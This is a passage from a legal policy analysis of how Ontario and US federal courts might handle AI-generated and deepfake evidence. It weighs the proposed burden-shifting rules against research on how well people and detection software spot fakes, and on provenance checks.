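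A civil court has little reason to accept a vague claim of fakery when such claims fail even in these criminal cases, where the prosecution must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. In Medow, however, Jones accepted as common knowledge that convincing deepfakes are widespread. If a civil judge did the same, and the proposed rule required nothing more to show that an item "could reasonably" be AI-generated, the accused's argument in Medow would be enough to shift the burden to the other side.

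In late October 2026, Mach noted that there was no reported Canadian civil ruling on attempted deepfake evidence. The absence of rulings is a poor measure of how often people try to use fakes, because some fakes go undetected, a party may settle or withdraw an item before a judge has to decide, and a judge may reject a witness's story without saying who or what made the recording.

Some Canadian litigants already openly use chatbots to produce evidence. A contributor to Slaw describes a British Columbia party who supported his case with material from ChatGPT and Claude. The tribunal disregarded the material, which was much easier to deal with than a deepfake because the tribunal knew where it came from.

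### One voice message under three sets of rules

Suppose the voice message arrived through an internet messaging app, and no company has a useful record of it. The cyclist testifies that it came from an account in the driver's name and sounded like the driver. In one version of the case, a stranger cloned the driver's voice, and in the other, the driver left the message and now regrets it.

In both versions the driver says, "That wasn't me." Without other evidence, the judge has the same information in each case and has to make the same decision, which will be wrong in one of them. The rules can produce different results only if other evidence distinguishes the two cases.

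Suppose the driver's expert finds that the same breath occurs three times in the fake message, with an identical waveform each time, and the cyclist can't produce the original file. For the genuine message, suppose the cyclist still has the original and the speaker mentions a detail that only the driver would have known.

| Evidence before the judge | Present law | July 2025 test | October 2026 summary |
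|---|---|---|---|
| Fake message, repeated breaths, no original | Comes in, and the trier of fact decides its weight | Probably stays out, if doubts about authenticity reduce its probative value | Probably stays out, because the judge can find that AI made it |
| Genuine message, original file, private detail | Comes in | Should come in, perhaps after a hearing | Should come in, perhaps after the cyclist answers the challenge |
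| Either message, with only the cyclist's word against the driver's | Comes in | Unclear | Depends on who has to prove what |

If the voice message is fake, the present law protects the driver only when the trier of fact weighs the evidence. The cyclist's testimony is enough to get the message admitted, and the expert's findings would normally affect only its weight. The trier of fact may well reject the message after hearing the expert, but will already have heard a confession in what sounds like the driver's voice.

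The July test would let the judge act earlier. The cyclist would have to justify the message because it is believable and its repeated breaths are a reason to think someone fabricated it. But the cyclist's lawyer could argue that a confession is the most probative evidence in the case. The judge would have to answer that a confession has little probative value if the driver probably never made it, and would then in effect be deciding whether the message is authentic.

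The October procedure leads to the same result more directly. The expert's evidence would satisfy the driver's initial burden. The cyclist would respond with honest testimony about receiving the message, but that wouldn't show who made it. The judge could then find that AI produced the recording, and the cyclist would have no evidence to rebut the presumption.

The present law works well for the genuine message and costs little. The new procedures should reach the same result, but the cyclist might first have to pay for an expert and attend a hearing. A driver who lost the challenge could still delay the case by several months or pay less to settle.

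The outcome is least certain when the only evidence is one person's word against another's. A sworn denial is evidence, so a judge might find that it alone makes fabrication a reasonable possibility. If the cyclist then has to prove the message is authentic, a driver willing to lie under oath could keep out a genuine confession. But if the driver has to prove that AI made the message, an innocent driver gets little more protection than the present law provides.

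### Discouraging baseless challenges

The simplest protection is to require specific evidence of fabrication before the proponent has to respond. Lee gives examples from the Canadian Judicial Council's guidance: unexplained edits, gaps in the file's history, missing originals, or a motive to fabricate the item. None of these proves that a recording is fake, since people often lose original files and most opponents in a lawsuit have a motive to lie. But two or three of them together would be a reasonable basis for a closer look.

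The rule could also require a sworn statement at little expense, which would help if the challenger has personal knowledge. A lawyer can truthfully argue that a message could be fake, but the driver would have to swear, "I did not leave that message", and then face cross-examination and a possible perjury charge if it was a lie. This would work less well for a stranger's dashcam video, because the driver might not know whether it was accurate.

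The cyclist should be held to the same standard. The Council's guidance warns judges about carefully worded statements such as "I received this video from another person", which may show only that the witness has the file. If both sides had to swear to what they knew, the judge could see early whether anyone could vouch for the message.

Costs orders are the usual penalty for wasting an opponent's time. In Ontario, the losing party generally pays part of the winner's legal costs, and courts can order it to pay more for unfounded allegations of fraud. If a driver challenged a cyclist's evidence as fabricated without any basis, a judge could order the driver to pay for the cyclist's expert and the hearing before the case ends. Prompt payment matters because the case may never reach a final judgment if the driver hopes to force a settlement.

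An automatic penalty for every failed challenge would be too harsh. A driver who finds repeated breaths in a recording and hires an expert has acted responsibly, even if the app's compression turns out to have caused the repetition. The driver also doesn't have to accuse the cyclist of fraud, since someone else may have made the message. Costs should depend on what the challenger knew and whether they dropped the challenge once the original file or other good evidence appeared. Costs also deter parties unevenly, because a large insurer can treat a $10,000 order as a business expense, while an unrepresented driver may be too frightened to raise a sound objection.

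Ontario's existing warnings about AI cover misuse of the technology. Naudie and colleagues describe a Superior Court practice direction that lists penalties for such misuse, including public reprimands, costs, dismissal, contempt proceedings and referral of lawyers to their regulator. But someone who falsely calls a real recording a deepfake may not have used AI at all. The Committee could address this gap by confirming that judges may order costs for challenges made without a reasonable basis, but Wilbur mentions no such provision.

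Early access to the original file would probably prevent more bad challenges than the threat of costs. The Council's guidance encourages parties to preserve files in their original format and disclose them early when they can reasonably expect a dispute about authenticity. If the cyclist provides the original at the start, a driver with honest doubts may be able to have an expert resolve them before anyone asks for a hearing. A driver who still wants to challenge the message would have to explain what is wrong with that file.

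## How well people and software detect fabricated evidence

The presumption in the October 2026 summary protects the driver only if the court can tell that AI made the voice message. In *AI-Generated Evidence is a Threat to Public Trust in the Courts*, Heaton, Cleary and Navin (2026) attribute the court's detection of the fake in Mendones, the California case, to obsolete technology and warn that future fakes won't be so obvious. Recent experiments support their warning. People do no better than chance at identifying images made by the best generators, and detection software often does worse.

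### What people can see and hear

The experiment closest to an Ontario civil case comes from Montreal. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) collected 200 genuine photographs of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. They had six AI image generators recreate each one, then showed 136 members of the public 20 images each, half of them genuine. Participants correctly identified images as genuine or AI-generated 64.8% of the time.

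Detection rates varied widely by generator, from 93% for fakes made with Qwen-Image-Plus to 48.5% for those made with Gemini-3-Pro-Image. Participants also rejected 35.8% of the genuine photographs, including 38% of those showing car damage and 51.3% of those showing receipts, where ordinary creases and crooked print made people suspicious. Nearly everyone who explained their answers wrote in Chinese, so Ontarians might judge receipts differently. Still, a litigant with a real photograph of a damaged car has reason to worry that jurors looking for fakes might reject it.

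The fastest fifth of the answers were 72% accurate and the slowest fifth 60.6%, probably because the hard images took longer. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy than speed, since participants who were completely certain were right 82% of the time. Participants couldn't zoom in and had no testimony or other exhibits, so a court that hears the whole case might do better.

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) used silent five-second video clips of one person speaking. The fakes came from seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. Viewers recognized 52.6% of the fakes and 76% of the real clips. Viewers had recognized 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two older collections.

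Shykula and colleagues describe 52.6% as near chance, which slightly understates the viewers' ability. Someone guessing would call real and fake clips fake equally often, but these viewers called at most 24% of the real clips fake. Their suspicion was therefore some evidence that a clip was fake, but not enough to decide a lawsuit.

The driver's problem is a cloned voice. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) cloned 40 people's voices from about four minutes of speech each. Fifty listeners had difficulty telling the clones from the real speakers when both read short sentences. The researchers had removed breaths and stutters from both sets of recordings, so the listeners lacked some clues that a long voice message might contain. The listeners also didn't know the speakers. The driver's spouse might do better, but a cyclist who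 heard the driver for two minutes at the roadside probably wouldn't. The clones date from 2024, and the technology may have improved in the two years since.

Reviews of this research reach mixed conclusions. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), which covers text, images and sound, counts 17 studies (2,285 participants) that cast doubt on people's ability to beat chance and six (916 participants) that found they could. The choice of material explains some of the disagreement. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) deliberately used 120 difficult images, and 165 people averaged 54%. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reports that untrained people often performed near chance against high-quality fake faces.

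Whether people expect a fake also matters. In one of the 30 studies in the review, participants identified a chatbot 85% of the time when researchers had warned them that they might be talking to one, but 52% of the time without a warning. A judge whom nobody has alerted to a possible deepfake is in a similar position to the unwarned participants, although the study tested conversations rather than recordings.

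The report from the University of Colorado Boulder recommends specialized training for judges and jurors, but a short course may not be enough. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices but didn't make them better at identifying those voices. Tan and colleagues suggest teaching people which flaws are normal in real photographs, which at least addresses the mistake their participants made with receipts.

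### Detection software

Researchers usually score a detector by its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen fake a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine item. A perfect detector scores 100%, and random guessing scores 50%. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) cites one detector that scored about 99% on standard laboratory collections and about 80% on a collection of deepfakes from the internet.

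Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of fakes that people shared on social media during 2024, was harder still. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), open-source detectors lost roughly half their AUC on it, which would reduce a score of 96% to about the level of guessing. No commercial system reached 90% accuracy.

Detectors also do poorly on newer video. Shykula and colleagues ran nine detectors on their 2026 clips and on an older benchmark, and scores were 18 to 45 percentage points lower on the 2026 clips. The detector that did best on the older material dropped from 94.3% to 49.8%. On clips from commercial generators it scored 34.5%, meaning it usually rated the real clip as more likely to be fake than the fake one. All nine were trained on an older collection of altered faces, which did not prepare them for wholly generated scenes. Courts will often face the same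 problem, because a forger can choose a generator that is newer than the detector.

*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) tested seven detectors on video from nine sources. When set to flag no more than 5% of genuine videos, the detectors caught on average only 2.8% to 7.5% of the fakes, depending on the source.

Compression also makes fabricated evidence harder to detect. Messaging apps and social media shrink files by discarding fine detail, which may include the traces a detector relies on. *LITE* (2026) reports that performance drops markedly after social-media compression, and *VendorBench-100* (2026) describes similar problems with resizing. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) explains that photographing a screen or scanning a print changes the signal again. A forger could do this on purpose, but an honest cyclist might also use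 a phone to film a dashcam's small screen.

Tan and colleagues tested two kinds of software on their photographs. Three specialized detectors, all several years old, caught 0%, 1.2% and 9.2% of the fakes. Four general-purpose AI models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, caught 44% on average, but only 5.9% of those from the generator whose fakes were hardest to detect. None of the four labeled a genuine photograph as fake.

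As with DNA software, agreement between programs is only weak evidence that they are right. All four models missed the same 38.8% of the fakes, about four times as many as one would expect if their errors were independent.

### What a positive result means

A detector that caught 90% of fakes and wrongly flagged 10% of genuine recordings would perform far better than detectors have on new video. Even then, the chance that a flagged recording is fake would depend on what share of all the recordings is fake.

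| Of 1,000 recordings | If 2% are fake | If 30% are fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes that the detector flags | 18 of 20 | 270 of 300 |
| Genuine recordings that it flags | 98 of 980 | 70 of 700 |
| Chance that a flagged recording is fake | 15.5% (18 of 116) | 79% (270 of 340) |
| Chance that an unflagged recording is fake | 0.2% (2 of 884) | 4.5% (30 of 660) |

An expert could truthfully testify that this program is right 90% of the time, and a judge could easily take that to mean there is a 90% chance that the voice message is fake. In the first column, however, the flagged message is probably genuine. A flag from this detector means the message is more likely fake than genuine only if the judge already thought there was more than a 10% chance that it was fake.

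Nobody can give the judge that starting figure, because the lack of Canadian civil rulings doesn't show how common fakes are. The judge has to estimate it from the rest of the case, such as a missing original or a speaker who gets the driver's habits wrong. The judge should also ask why the recording is in dispute. If the driver ran 50 of the cyclist's files through a detector and challenged the one it flagged, the challenge is not further evidence that the file is fake.

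A flag from one of the weaker detectors can be a reason to trust a video slightly more. Suppose 30% of disputed videos are fake, and a program flags 5% of genuine videos but only 2.8% of fakes. A flagged video then has about a 19% chance of being fake, down from 30%. If the program instead flags 7.5% of fakes, a flag raises the chance to 39%, and a clean result lowers it only to 29%.

The general-purpose models made no mistakes on 200 genuine photographs, which is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 1.5%. At that rate, if 2% of photographs were fake and a model caught 44% of them, a flagged photograph would have only a 38% chance of being fake.

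A flag from the detector could reasonably help the driver show that the message might be AI-generated, particularly if the detector has done well on similar recordings. The flag alone shouldn't be enough to find that AI made the message. The cyclist also shouldn't be able to end the dispute by producing a clean result.

### Checking where a recording came from

A court can also investigate a recording's history, which doesn't depend on spotting flaws in the sound or picture.

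An examiner would naturally start with the original file, which keeps detail that a compressed copy has lost and metadata such as the time and the device. The examiner can also compare it with other files from the same phone. A voice message in a format that the phone never uses would be suspicious. But people can edit metadata, and many apps remove it. A message that was fabricated from the start also has an original file, so it can pass this check.

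Chain of custody is a record of who has held the file and what they did with it. Examiners often calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, to show that the version in court matches the one they copied from the phone. The record and the hash protect well against later tampering, but they don't show what happened before the record began. Logs from a phone company with no stake in the case can help with the earlier period by showing whether the driver's phone called the cyclist's that evening.

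Witnesses can supply evidence that the file itself lacks. The Canadian Judicial Council's guidance, as Lee summarizes it, directs judges to decide claims of fakery on the rest of the evidence and lists cross-examination among the existing tools. Starling Lab (2026) suggests that American judges could let witnesses authenticate a recording only if they were at the scene. This would stop someone from vouching for a video merely because they recognize the person in it. It would also make a genuine security camera recording of an empty street harder to authenticate, and it doesn't suit a voice message, because the driver may have been alone while speaking.

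The newest option is a signed provenance record. Under the C2PA standard, a camera or editing program attaches a cryptographically signed record of how it made or changed a file. Software can then check whether anyone has altered the file or the record since. Tan and colleagues point out that some commercial generators don't use such systems, and that people can run other generators on their own computers without any marking. A screenshot also doesn't keep the original file's record, so a missing record is weak evidence of whether a file is genuine.

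A valid signature identifies the device or program that signed the file, but it doesn't prove that what the file shows is real. For example, a camera pointed at a screen would sign a picture of a deepfake. Some generators instead hide a watermark, such as Google's SynthID, in the image. Tan and colleagues explain that a forger can remove the watermark by having another AI model repaint the picture slightly.

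Provenance records are more useful for defending genuine recordings than for exposing fakes. A cyclist whose dashcam digitally signs its footage could answer a baseless challenge at little expense. Courts shouldn't require signatures, though, because that would penalize anyone with an older phone or camera.

### Whether people can disregard a known fake

Lauwers argues for an early ruling because a court can't undo a fake's effect by identifying it. "You can't unring the bell," he said at the June 2026 webinar, Law Times reported.

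Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, ran three experiments to test whether deepfake videos influence viewers who have been warned about them. In the first, with 175 Americans, one group was warned that a video was a deepfake and then watched it show a fictional official admitting to a bribe. A control group watched a version in which noise covered the incriminating words. Both groups rated the official's guilt from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". The warned group averaged 0.87 and the control group −0.40, a difference of 0.96 standard deviations, which is large by the usual standards of psychology.

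Disbelief doesn't explain the result, though some participants may have disbelieved the warning. Of the 52 warned viewers who accepted that the video was fake, 28 still relied on what the official said in it to conclude that he was guilty.

The second experiment, with 275 people, measured how much the warning helped. Viewers of the deepfake averaged 2.14 without a warning and 0.62 with one, while the control group averaged −0.29. The warning removed about 63% of the video's effect, leaving an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. In the third experiment, with 223 people in Britain, a fake video showed a vegan influencer confessing to eating a burger. More than half of those warned before watching believed the confession because of the video.

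*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 1,250 people each, in which a deepfake witness named a local politician as the driver in a hit-and-run. A deepfake warning lowered guilt ratings, accounting for about 13% of the variation in the first experiment and 6% in the second, after allowing for other factors. But warned viewers still rated the politician guiltier than people who saw no video. In the second experiment, the video's effect fell by only about half among viewers who got the warning and also learned that the supposed witness had fraud convictions.

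These results are good evidence that a label isn't enough, but the problem is probably smaller in court than they suggest. Spearing and colleagues told viewers that the content was "likely to be false", which left them some reason to give it weight. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that their participants may have treated a fictional confession as part of the story. These participants also had little other evidence about what happened, whereas a trial offers more.

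Some research has found weaker or shorter-lived effects. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) found, with 443 participants, that homemade political deepfakes planted false memories but weren't consistently more effective than plain text. A follow-up with 300 people found no lasting measurable change in beliefs or memories after a debriefing. A full explanation afterwards may work better than a one-line warning beforehand. PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes another experiment in which fact-checks failed to repair politicians' reputations, although the bad feelings had largely faded within a week, which is too late to help if a jury deliberates the next morning.

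Older research on juries supports Lauwers, though it isn't about deepfakes. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* recounts a 1950s study in which mock jurors learned that a defendant had insurance. Jurors the judge told to ignore this awarded more money than those who heard it without objection. However, jurors may feel justified in using inadmissible evidence because it is often true, and that reason doesn't apply to a fake. The Academy of Social Sciences' *Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence* describes a mock jury exercise on video evidence, but the video was genuine. None of these studies tested judges.

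General warnings about deepfakes can also lead people to discount real evidence. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, a reminder that deepfakes exist lowered the guilt rating for a genuine confession from 2.18 to 1.49. A judge who gave every jury such a reminder would weaken real evidence in cases where nobody had faked anything.

### Who should decide

If the cyclist's case goes before a jury, the trial judge can decide without the jurors in the room whether to admit the voice message, so they never hear it if the judge excludes it. This is ordinary practice and already meets most of Lauwers's concern.

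Most civil trials in Ontario have no jury, so the judge who listens to the message to decide whether it is fake also decides whether the driver was texting. Formally excluding a proven fake changes very little for that judge, who would have given it no weight anyway. In most cases, then, the presumption protects against the message's lingering influence only if someone other than the trial judge decides whether to exclude it, and Wilbur doesn't report who would.

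Moving the decision to someone else before trial, as Lauwers suggested, would require at least four things in Ontario:

- **An early deadline.** The driver would have to raise the challenge well before trial, with enough time to get the original file and an expert.
- **A different decision-maker.** Another judge, or an associate judge (a judicial officer who hears many pre-trial motions), would make the ruling. Judges who conduct pre-trial conferences already generally don't preside at the trial.
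- **A clean trial record.** The parties would have to remove the supposed confession from affidavits, expert reports and written arguments. Swapping the recording for a transcript might not help, given that plain text sometimes works as well as a deepfake.
- **A ruling that lasts.** The trial judge couldn't reopen the question without new evidence, and if some appeared during the trial, another judge would have to be available.

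The trial judge might still need to know that the cyclist had offered a fake, because that could be relevant to the cyclist's honesty. The early ruling could record that the evidence was fabricated without repeating its words.

The main drawback of an early ruling is that the judge would know less. In Lenihan, the custody case, Justice McGee warned that a fake may be detectable only when the evidence is considered as a whole. A judge at a preliminary hearing would probably work from written statements, without watching the cyclist and the driver testify, and the detectors aren't good enough to make up for that. The trial judge can still reject a message that the early judge wrongly admitted, but the cyclist couldn't use a genuine confession at trial if the early judge had excluded it.

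A judge ruling before trial should therefore exclude a recording only when the evidence of fakery is strong, and leave doubtful ones to the trial judge. This fits the research reasonably well, because the experiments concern people who can't disregard a video after learning it is fake, whereas a judge who is unsure about a recording has good reason to keep it in mind while hearing the other evidence.

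A separate hearing also costs money and needs a second judge, who could be hard to find in a small courthouse. The parties to a modest claim might sensibly agree to let the trial judge decide everything, and the rule should allow that.

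## What other courts and rule-makers have done

Ontario is writing a binding rule on deepfakes before any reported Canadian civil decision has dealt with a deepfake. The Canadian Judicial Council has chosen to publish guidance on applying the existing law. In the United States, the committee that drafts evidence rules for the federal courts has written a deepfake rule very similar to Ontario's but has so far decided not to propose it.

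### Guidance for Canadian judges

The Canadian Judicial Council released its *Guidance for Canadian Judges on Evaluating Digital Media Evidence* on 20 October 2026, along with a second edition of its advice on how courts may use AI. Mach reports that the guidance on evidence has checklists for acknowledged, unacknowledged and indirect AI evidence. Ontario's proposal is built around the first two.

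For acknowledged AI evidence, the Council is mainly concerned with reliability and suggests that judges assess it as they would an expert's evidence. According to Lee, they should ask whether the field accepts the tool, whether its method can be explained and tested, what its error rates are, whether a person oversaw it, and whether the witness can explain how the AI shaped the result. Judges should also remember that technology can seem more precise than it is. Ontario's list is more specific about what a party might have to hand over, including the training data and the prompts.

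The concern with unacknowledged AI evidence is authenticity. The guidance advises judges not to rely on visual inspection, because the flaws that now expose deepfakes may soon disappear. It treats detection software as a screening aid and says a party who relies on a detector should call an expert to explain its method and error rates. This is good advice, because detectors have performed badly on new video.

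The Council also separates a challenge to a file from a challenge to what the file shows. A party can use logs and storage records to rebut only the first, so Ontario's statutory test of how a file was stored offers little protection against a recording that was false from the start.

Indirect AI evidence is material that AI helped someone prepare, such as an affidavit or an expert's report, where the AI output isn't itself the exhibit. The concern here is accountability, so the judge should ask whether the signer checked the document before signing, knows which facts support each statement, and can distinguish their own knowledge from the software's wording.

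Ontario needs to decide how to treat this third kind. Suppose the cyclist dictates an account of the collision and a chatbot turns it into an affidavit. Under a literal reading of the proposed rule, the affidavit is partly the product of AI, so the cyclist might have to disclose the chatbot and prove that it is valid and reliable. If the cyclist didn't disclose it, the affidavit could be presumed inadmissible. That would be excessive, because the driver's lawyer can cross-examine the cyclist about every sentence. The Council's approach is better, and the final rule could adopt it by exempting documents that a witness has reviewed and sworn to.

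The Council says judges shouldn't accept a claim that a recording is fake merely because deepfakes exist, but they shouldn't dismiss it without considering it either. It says the challenger needs some evidence about the particular recording. Ontario's October 2026 summary, as Wilbur describes it, doesn't clearly require such evidence.

Guidance has some advantages over a rule. The Council could publish it without asking whether a regulation can change the law of evidence, and it is useful in family and criminal cases, which Ontario's civil rules don't cover. The National Center for State Courts provides something similar for American state courts in *AI-generated evidence*, a set of materials that includes bench cards (short reference sheets for judges) and a webinar.

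But guidance can't change the threshold for admitting evidence. An Ontario judge could follow the Council's guidance fully and still have to admit the cloned message, because the Court of Appeal has said that even a realistic claim of tampering normally goes to weight. The guidance would help the judge most at the next stage, when deciding whether to believe the message. Kathryn Manning, who sits on the Ontario Subcommittee, told Mach that lawyers want judges to have the tools for this fast-moving area, which is consistent with wanting both guidance and a rule.

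### The American rule on AI output

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, chaired by federal judge Furman, has studied AI since 2023. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes the same two problems that Ontario identified: output that is acknowledged to come from AI but may be unreliable, and deepfakes.

The first problem comes from a gap in Rule 702, the federal rule on expert testimony. An expert who relies on an AI program must show the judge that the method is reliable. The rule doesn't clearly apply if the party skips the expert and offers the output directly or through an ordinary witness. Furman gives the example of a face recognition result presented by someone who "pressed the button" but doesn't know how the system works.

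Proposed Rule 707 was meant to close the gap. The version the committee released in August 2025 covered "machine-generated" evidence that a party offered without an expert and that would count as expert testimony if it came from a witness. Under Rule 702's four standards, this evidence would have to help the trier of fact, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and reflect a reliable application of them to the case. The rule exempted "simple scientific instruments".

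The committee held two public hearings in January 2026 and had received 59 written comments by the February deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. Most commenters found "machine-generated" too broad, and some found the exemption for simple instruments vague. Others wanted separate standards for AI evidence instead of the ones used for experts. Professor Daniel Capra, the committee's Reporter, who prepares its drafts, recommended against separate standards because AI output would then face one test when an expert relied on it and another when no expert did.

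Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argues that the rule would probably encourage parties to introduce unreliable evidence. This is plausible, because a rule that explains how to get AI output admitted without an expert may encourage them to try. But the objection assumes that judges would otherwise exclude the output. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who has been involved in developing the rule, told the committee that a judge can already admit a program's analysis through a lay witness without testing its reliability. If she is right, the rule would restrict an existing way to admit AI output.

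The Justice Department and defenders also disagreed about whether anyone is taking that path. The Department said the problem hasn't yet appeared in court, and it would prefer no rule. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender from Idaho, said that defenders already see such evidence. She distinguished between software that copies the contents of a phone, which may need no expert, and an AI tool that searches the copy for patterns and infers relationships between people. Both sides have an interest in the answer, since prosecutors offer much of this evidence and defenders have to respond to it. But Owens could point to real cases in the Reporter's memorandum, which are enough to refute the claim that there are none.

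### What the revised draft would require

On 7 May 2026 the committee decided to take no action on Rule 707 for the time being. It did agree on a revised draft to study further. The main changes were these:

- "Artificial intelligence" replaces "machine-generated", with a definition taken from a 2020 federal statute.
- The exemption for simple instruments is gone. The rule instead exempts facts that a court can accept without proof, such as distances on Google Maps.
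- The party offering the evidence must give reasonable notice, or the court will exclude it.
- The party must "ordinarily" provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances the court may rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

The committee chose the last of these as a compromise, partly because software may become easier to validate without an expert. It rejected two stricter options. One would have required an expert in every case to establish reliability before the judge. The other would also have required an expert at trial, so that the other side had someone to cross-examine.

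The revised draft answers a question that Ontario's July 2025 text left open, whether AI output can be admitted without a qualified person to support it. If the cyclist offered a printout of the car's speed, an American judge would normally want to hear from an expert first. But the expert might give evidence only to the judge, perhaps by affidavit, and the jury could then see the printout with no witness for the other side to question. The draft note suggests telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. The expert's absence matters less in Ontario, where most civil trials have no jury and the judge who decides the case could also have read the expert's explanation.

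The note accompanying the draft lists matters for the judge to consider, including whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar conditions, and whether independent evaluators can access it. The last item would be a useful addition to Ontario's list. If a vendor refused to let outsiders test its speed program, the judge would have a reason to doubt the program, even if the cyclist had no control over the refusal. Ontario's proposal addresses prompts and discrimination under human rights law, which the American text does not mention.

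The draft is fairly strict about programs that nobody can explain. A court should usually find that the party hasn't shown the method to be reliable, although an expert can overcome this by describing how the program was trained and showing that it has a low error rate. Parties will often need this exception, because most modern AI programs can't be explained.

The definition is no easier to apply than Ontario's. It covers systems that "make predictions, recommendations or decisions", which describes an insurer's risk-scoring system better than a program that sharpens video. The Justice Department objected that its own definition is different, and committee members wanted technical experts to advise them on the wording.

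### The deepfake rule in reserve

The committee's draft on deepfakes, Rule 901(c), also has two steps. A party who says that generative AI fabricated an item must first present "evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication". The proponent must then show that the item is more likely than not authentic, or the judge will exclude it. The draft keeps the basic structure of the Grossman and Grimm proposal, but the judge decides whether the item is authentic instead of weighing its probative value against its prejudicial effect.

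The American draft's first step is harder for the challenger than Ontario's appears to be. Under the October 2026 summary, the driver has to show that the voice message *could reasonably* have been AI-generated, while the American draft requires enough evidence for a reasonable person to conclude that it *was*. If a judge saw a real but modest chance that the message was fake, the challenge might proceed in Ontario but be stopped under the American draft.

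The second step is much clearer than Ontario's. If the judge can't tell whether the message is genuine, the cyclist loses, because the cyclist had to prove that it was. According to the draft note, testimony from a witness with knowledge won't ordinarily be enough at this step, since the witness may sincerely believe a deepfake is real. The cyclist's evidence about the number and the voice would get the message admitted under current law in either country, but probably not under this rule.

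Much depends on how easily a challenger can get past the first step. Furman suggested that it might be fairly easy, because a defendant could swear that he wasn't the person in the video. Capra replied that the judge would have to find such a statement sufficient, and that a bare claim would not be enough. But many judges would find a sworn denial sufficient, and the American draft would then protect a lying driver as well as an honest one.

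Elizabeth Shapiro, the Justice Department's representative, raised the opposite difficulty. She asked how an honest challenger could ever make the first showing if deepfakes are really undetectable. Capra acknowledged the problem but thought other signs might be enough, such as the device on which the item originated or its place among other genuine items. Ontario's lower first step makes a challenge easier for the honest driver with little to go on, but also for a dishonest one.

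Ontario should copy the American draft's notice requirement, whatever it decides about the burden. Under the draft, a challenger must give reasonable notice before trial, unless the court orders otherwise, so that the proponent has time to respond.

The draft doesn't create a new penalty for baseless claims that real evidence is fake. According to its note, judges can already stop them. In *United States v. Peterson*, an appeal court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how easily a text message can be faked, because the defence had not connected it to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy*, a New York federal court overturned a verdict for the defendant after defence counsel baselessly told the jury that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". As in *Peterson*, an Ontario judge could exclude a general lecture on voice cloning that isn't connected to the recording in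 the case.

### Why the American committee waited

The main reason for waiting was that there were few cases. The Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, surveyed all federal trial judges, including bankruptcy judges. About 45% replied, and 15 of those 931 judges (1.6%) had encountered a deepfake challenge.

The survey results are good evidence that federal judges seldom hear such challenges, but they leave out fakes that nobody noticed. In one incident from the survey, for example, a defendant pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice for fabricating audiovisual evidence that had led to someone else's indictment. The matter came up only at sentencing, after the fake had done serious harm.

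Deepfakes may also be more common outside the federal courts. Furman thought they might appear more often in state courts, for example in family cases. The Justice Department was preparing a survey of administrative law judges, who hear benefit claims from many people without lawyers, and hoped for results in September. The federal survey is still relevant to Ontario, though, because the proposed rules wouldn't apply in family cases either.

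A narrow majority of the judges who had never faced a deepfake challenge thought the rules should be amended, and 82% of them said they would require some initial showing before considering a claim of fabrication. Judges would apparently impose something like the first step without a rule, but they can't raise the standard of proof without one. Furman called that change the "key innovation" of the draft.

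Committee members disagreed about whether deepfakes are a new problem. One argued that forgeries have always been hard to detect, that trial judges have plenty of experience with them, and that anyone who presents a deepfake is already committing a crime. Furman thought AI fakes differ because they are so easy to make and hard to detect, and because juries have trouble putting fake audio or video out of mind. Judge James Dever, who chairs the committee above Furman's, asked why the stricter standard should apply only to generative AI and not to all alleged forgeries.

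Ontario should also answer Dever's question, since a challenger may not know whether a forger used AI. A rule for all fabrications would also need no definition of AI. Capra answered that a general rule would disturb settled law, such as the treatment of social media evidence, to address older forgeries that are easier to catch. That is a reasonable ground for caution, but it doesn't help a challenger who can't tell how the evidence was forged.

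The committee ended the discussion without voting on Rule 901(c). It plans to perfect the text and keep it in reserve until deepfakes become a problem. But a federal evidence rule takes years to adopt, so this one would take effect long after the problem arose. A rule needs public comment and the approval of several bodies, including the Supreme Court, and then goes to Congress, which can block it. Furman told members that even if they published the draft that summer, it could not take effect before 1 December 2028, and they accepted a further delay of about a year.

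The next step was a symposium in October 2026 with technical experts and practising lawyers. Its purpose, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence* from the advocacy group Lawyers for Civil Justice, was to decide whether Rules 707 and 901(c) are necessary and, if so, how to make them workable. That month, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported warnings from OpenAI and Meta that deepfakes could challenge US courts.

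No formal decision from the October meeting had surfaced by 6 December 2026. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project because of the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rule-making and the difficulty of defining AI. If that is right, American federal courts will continue to handle deepfakes under the existing rules for some time.

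### What courts do without a new rule

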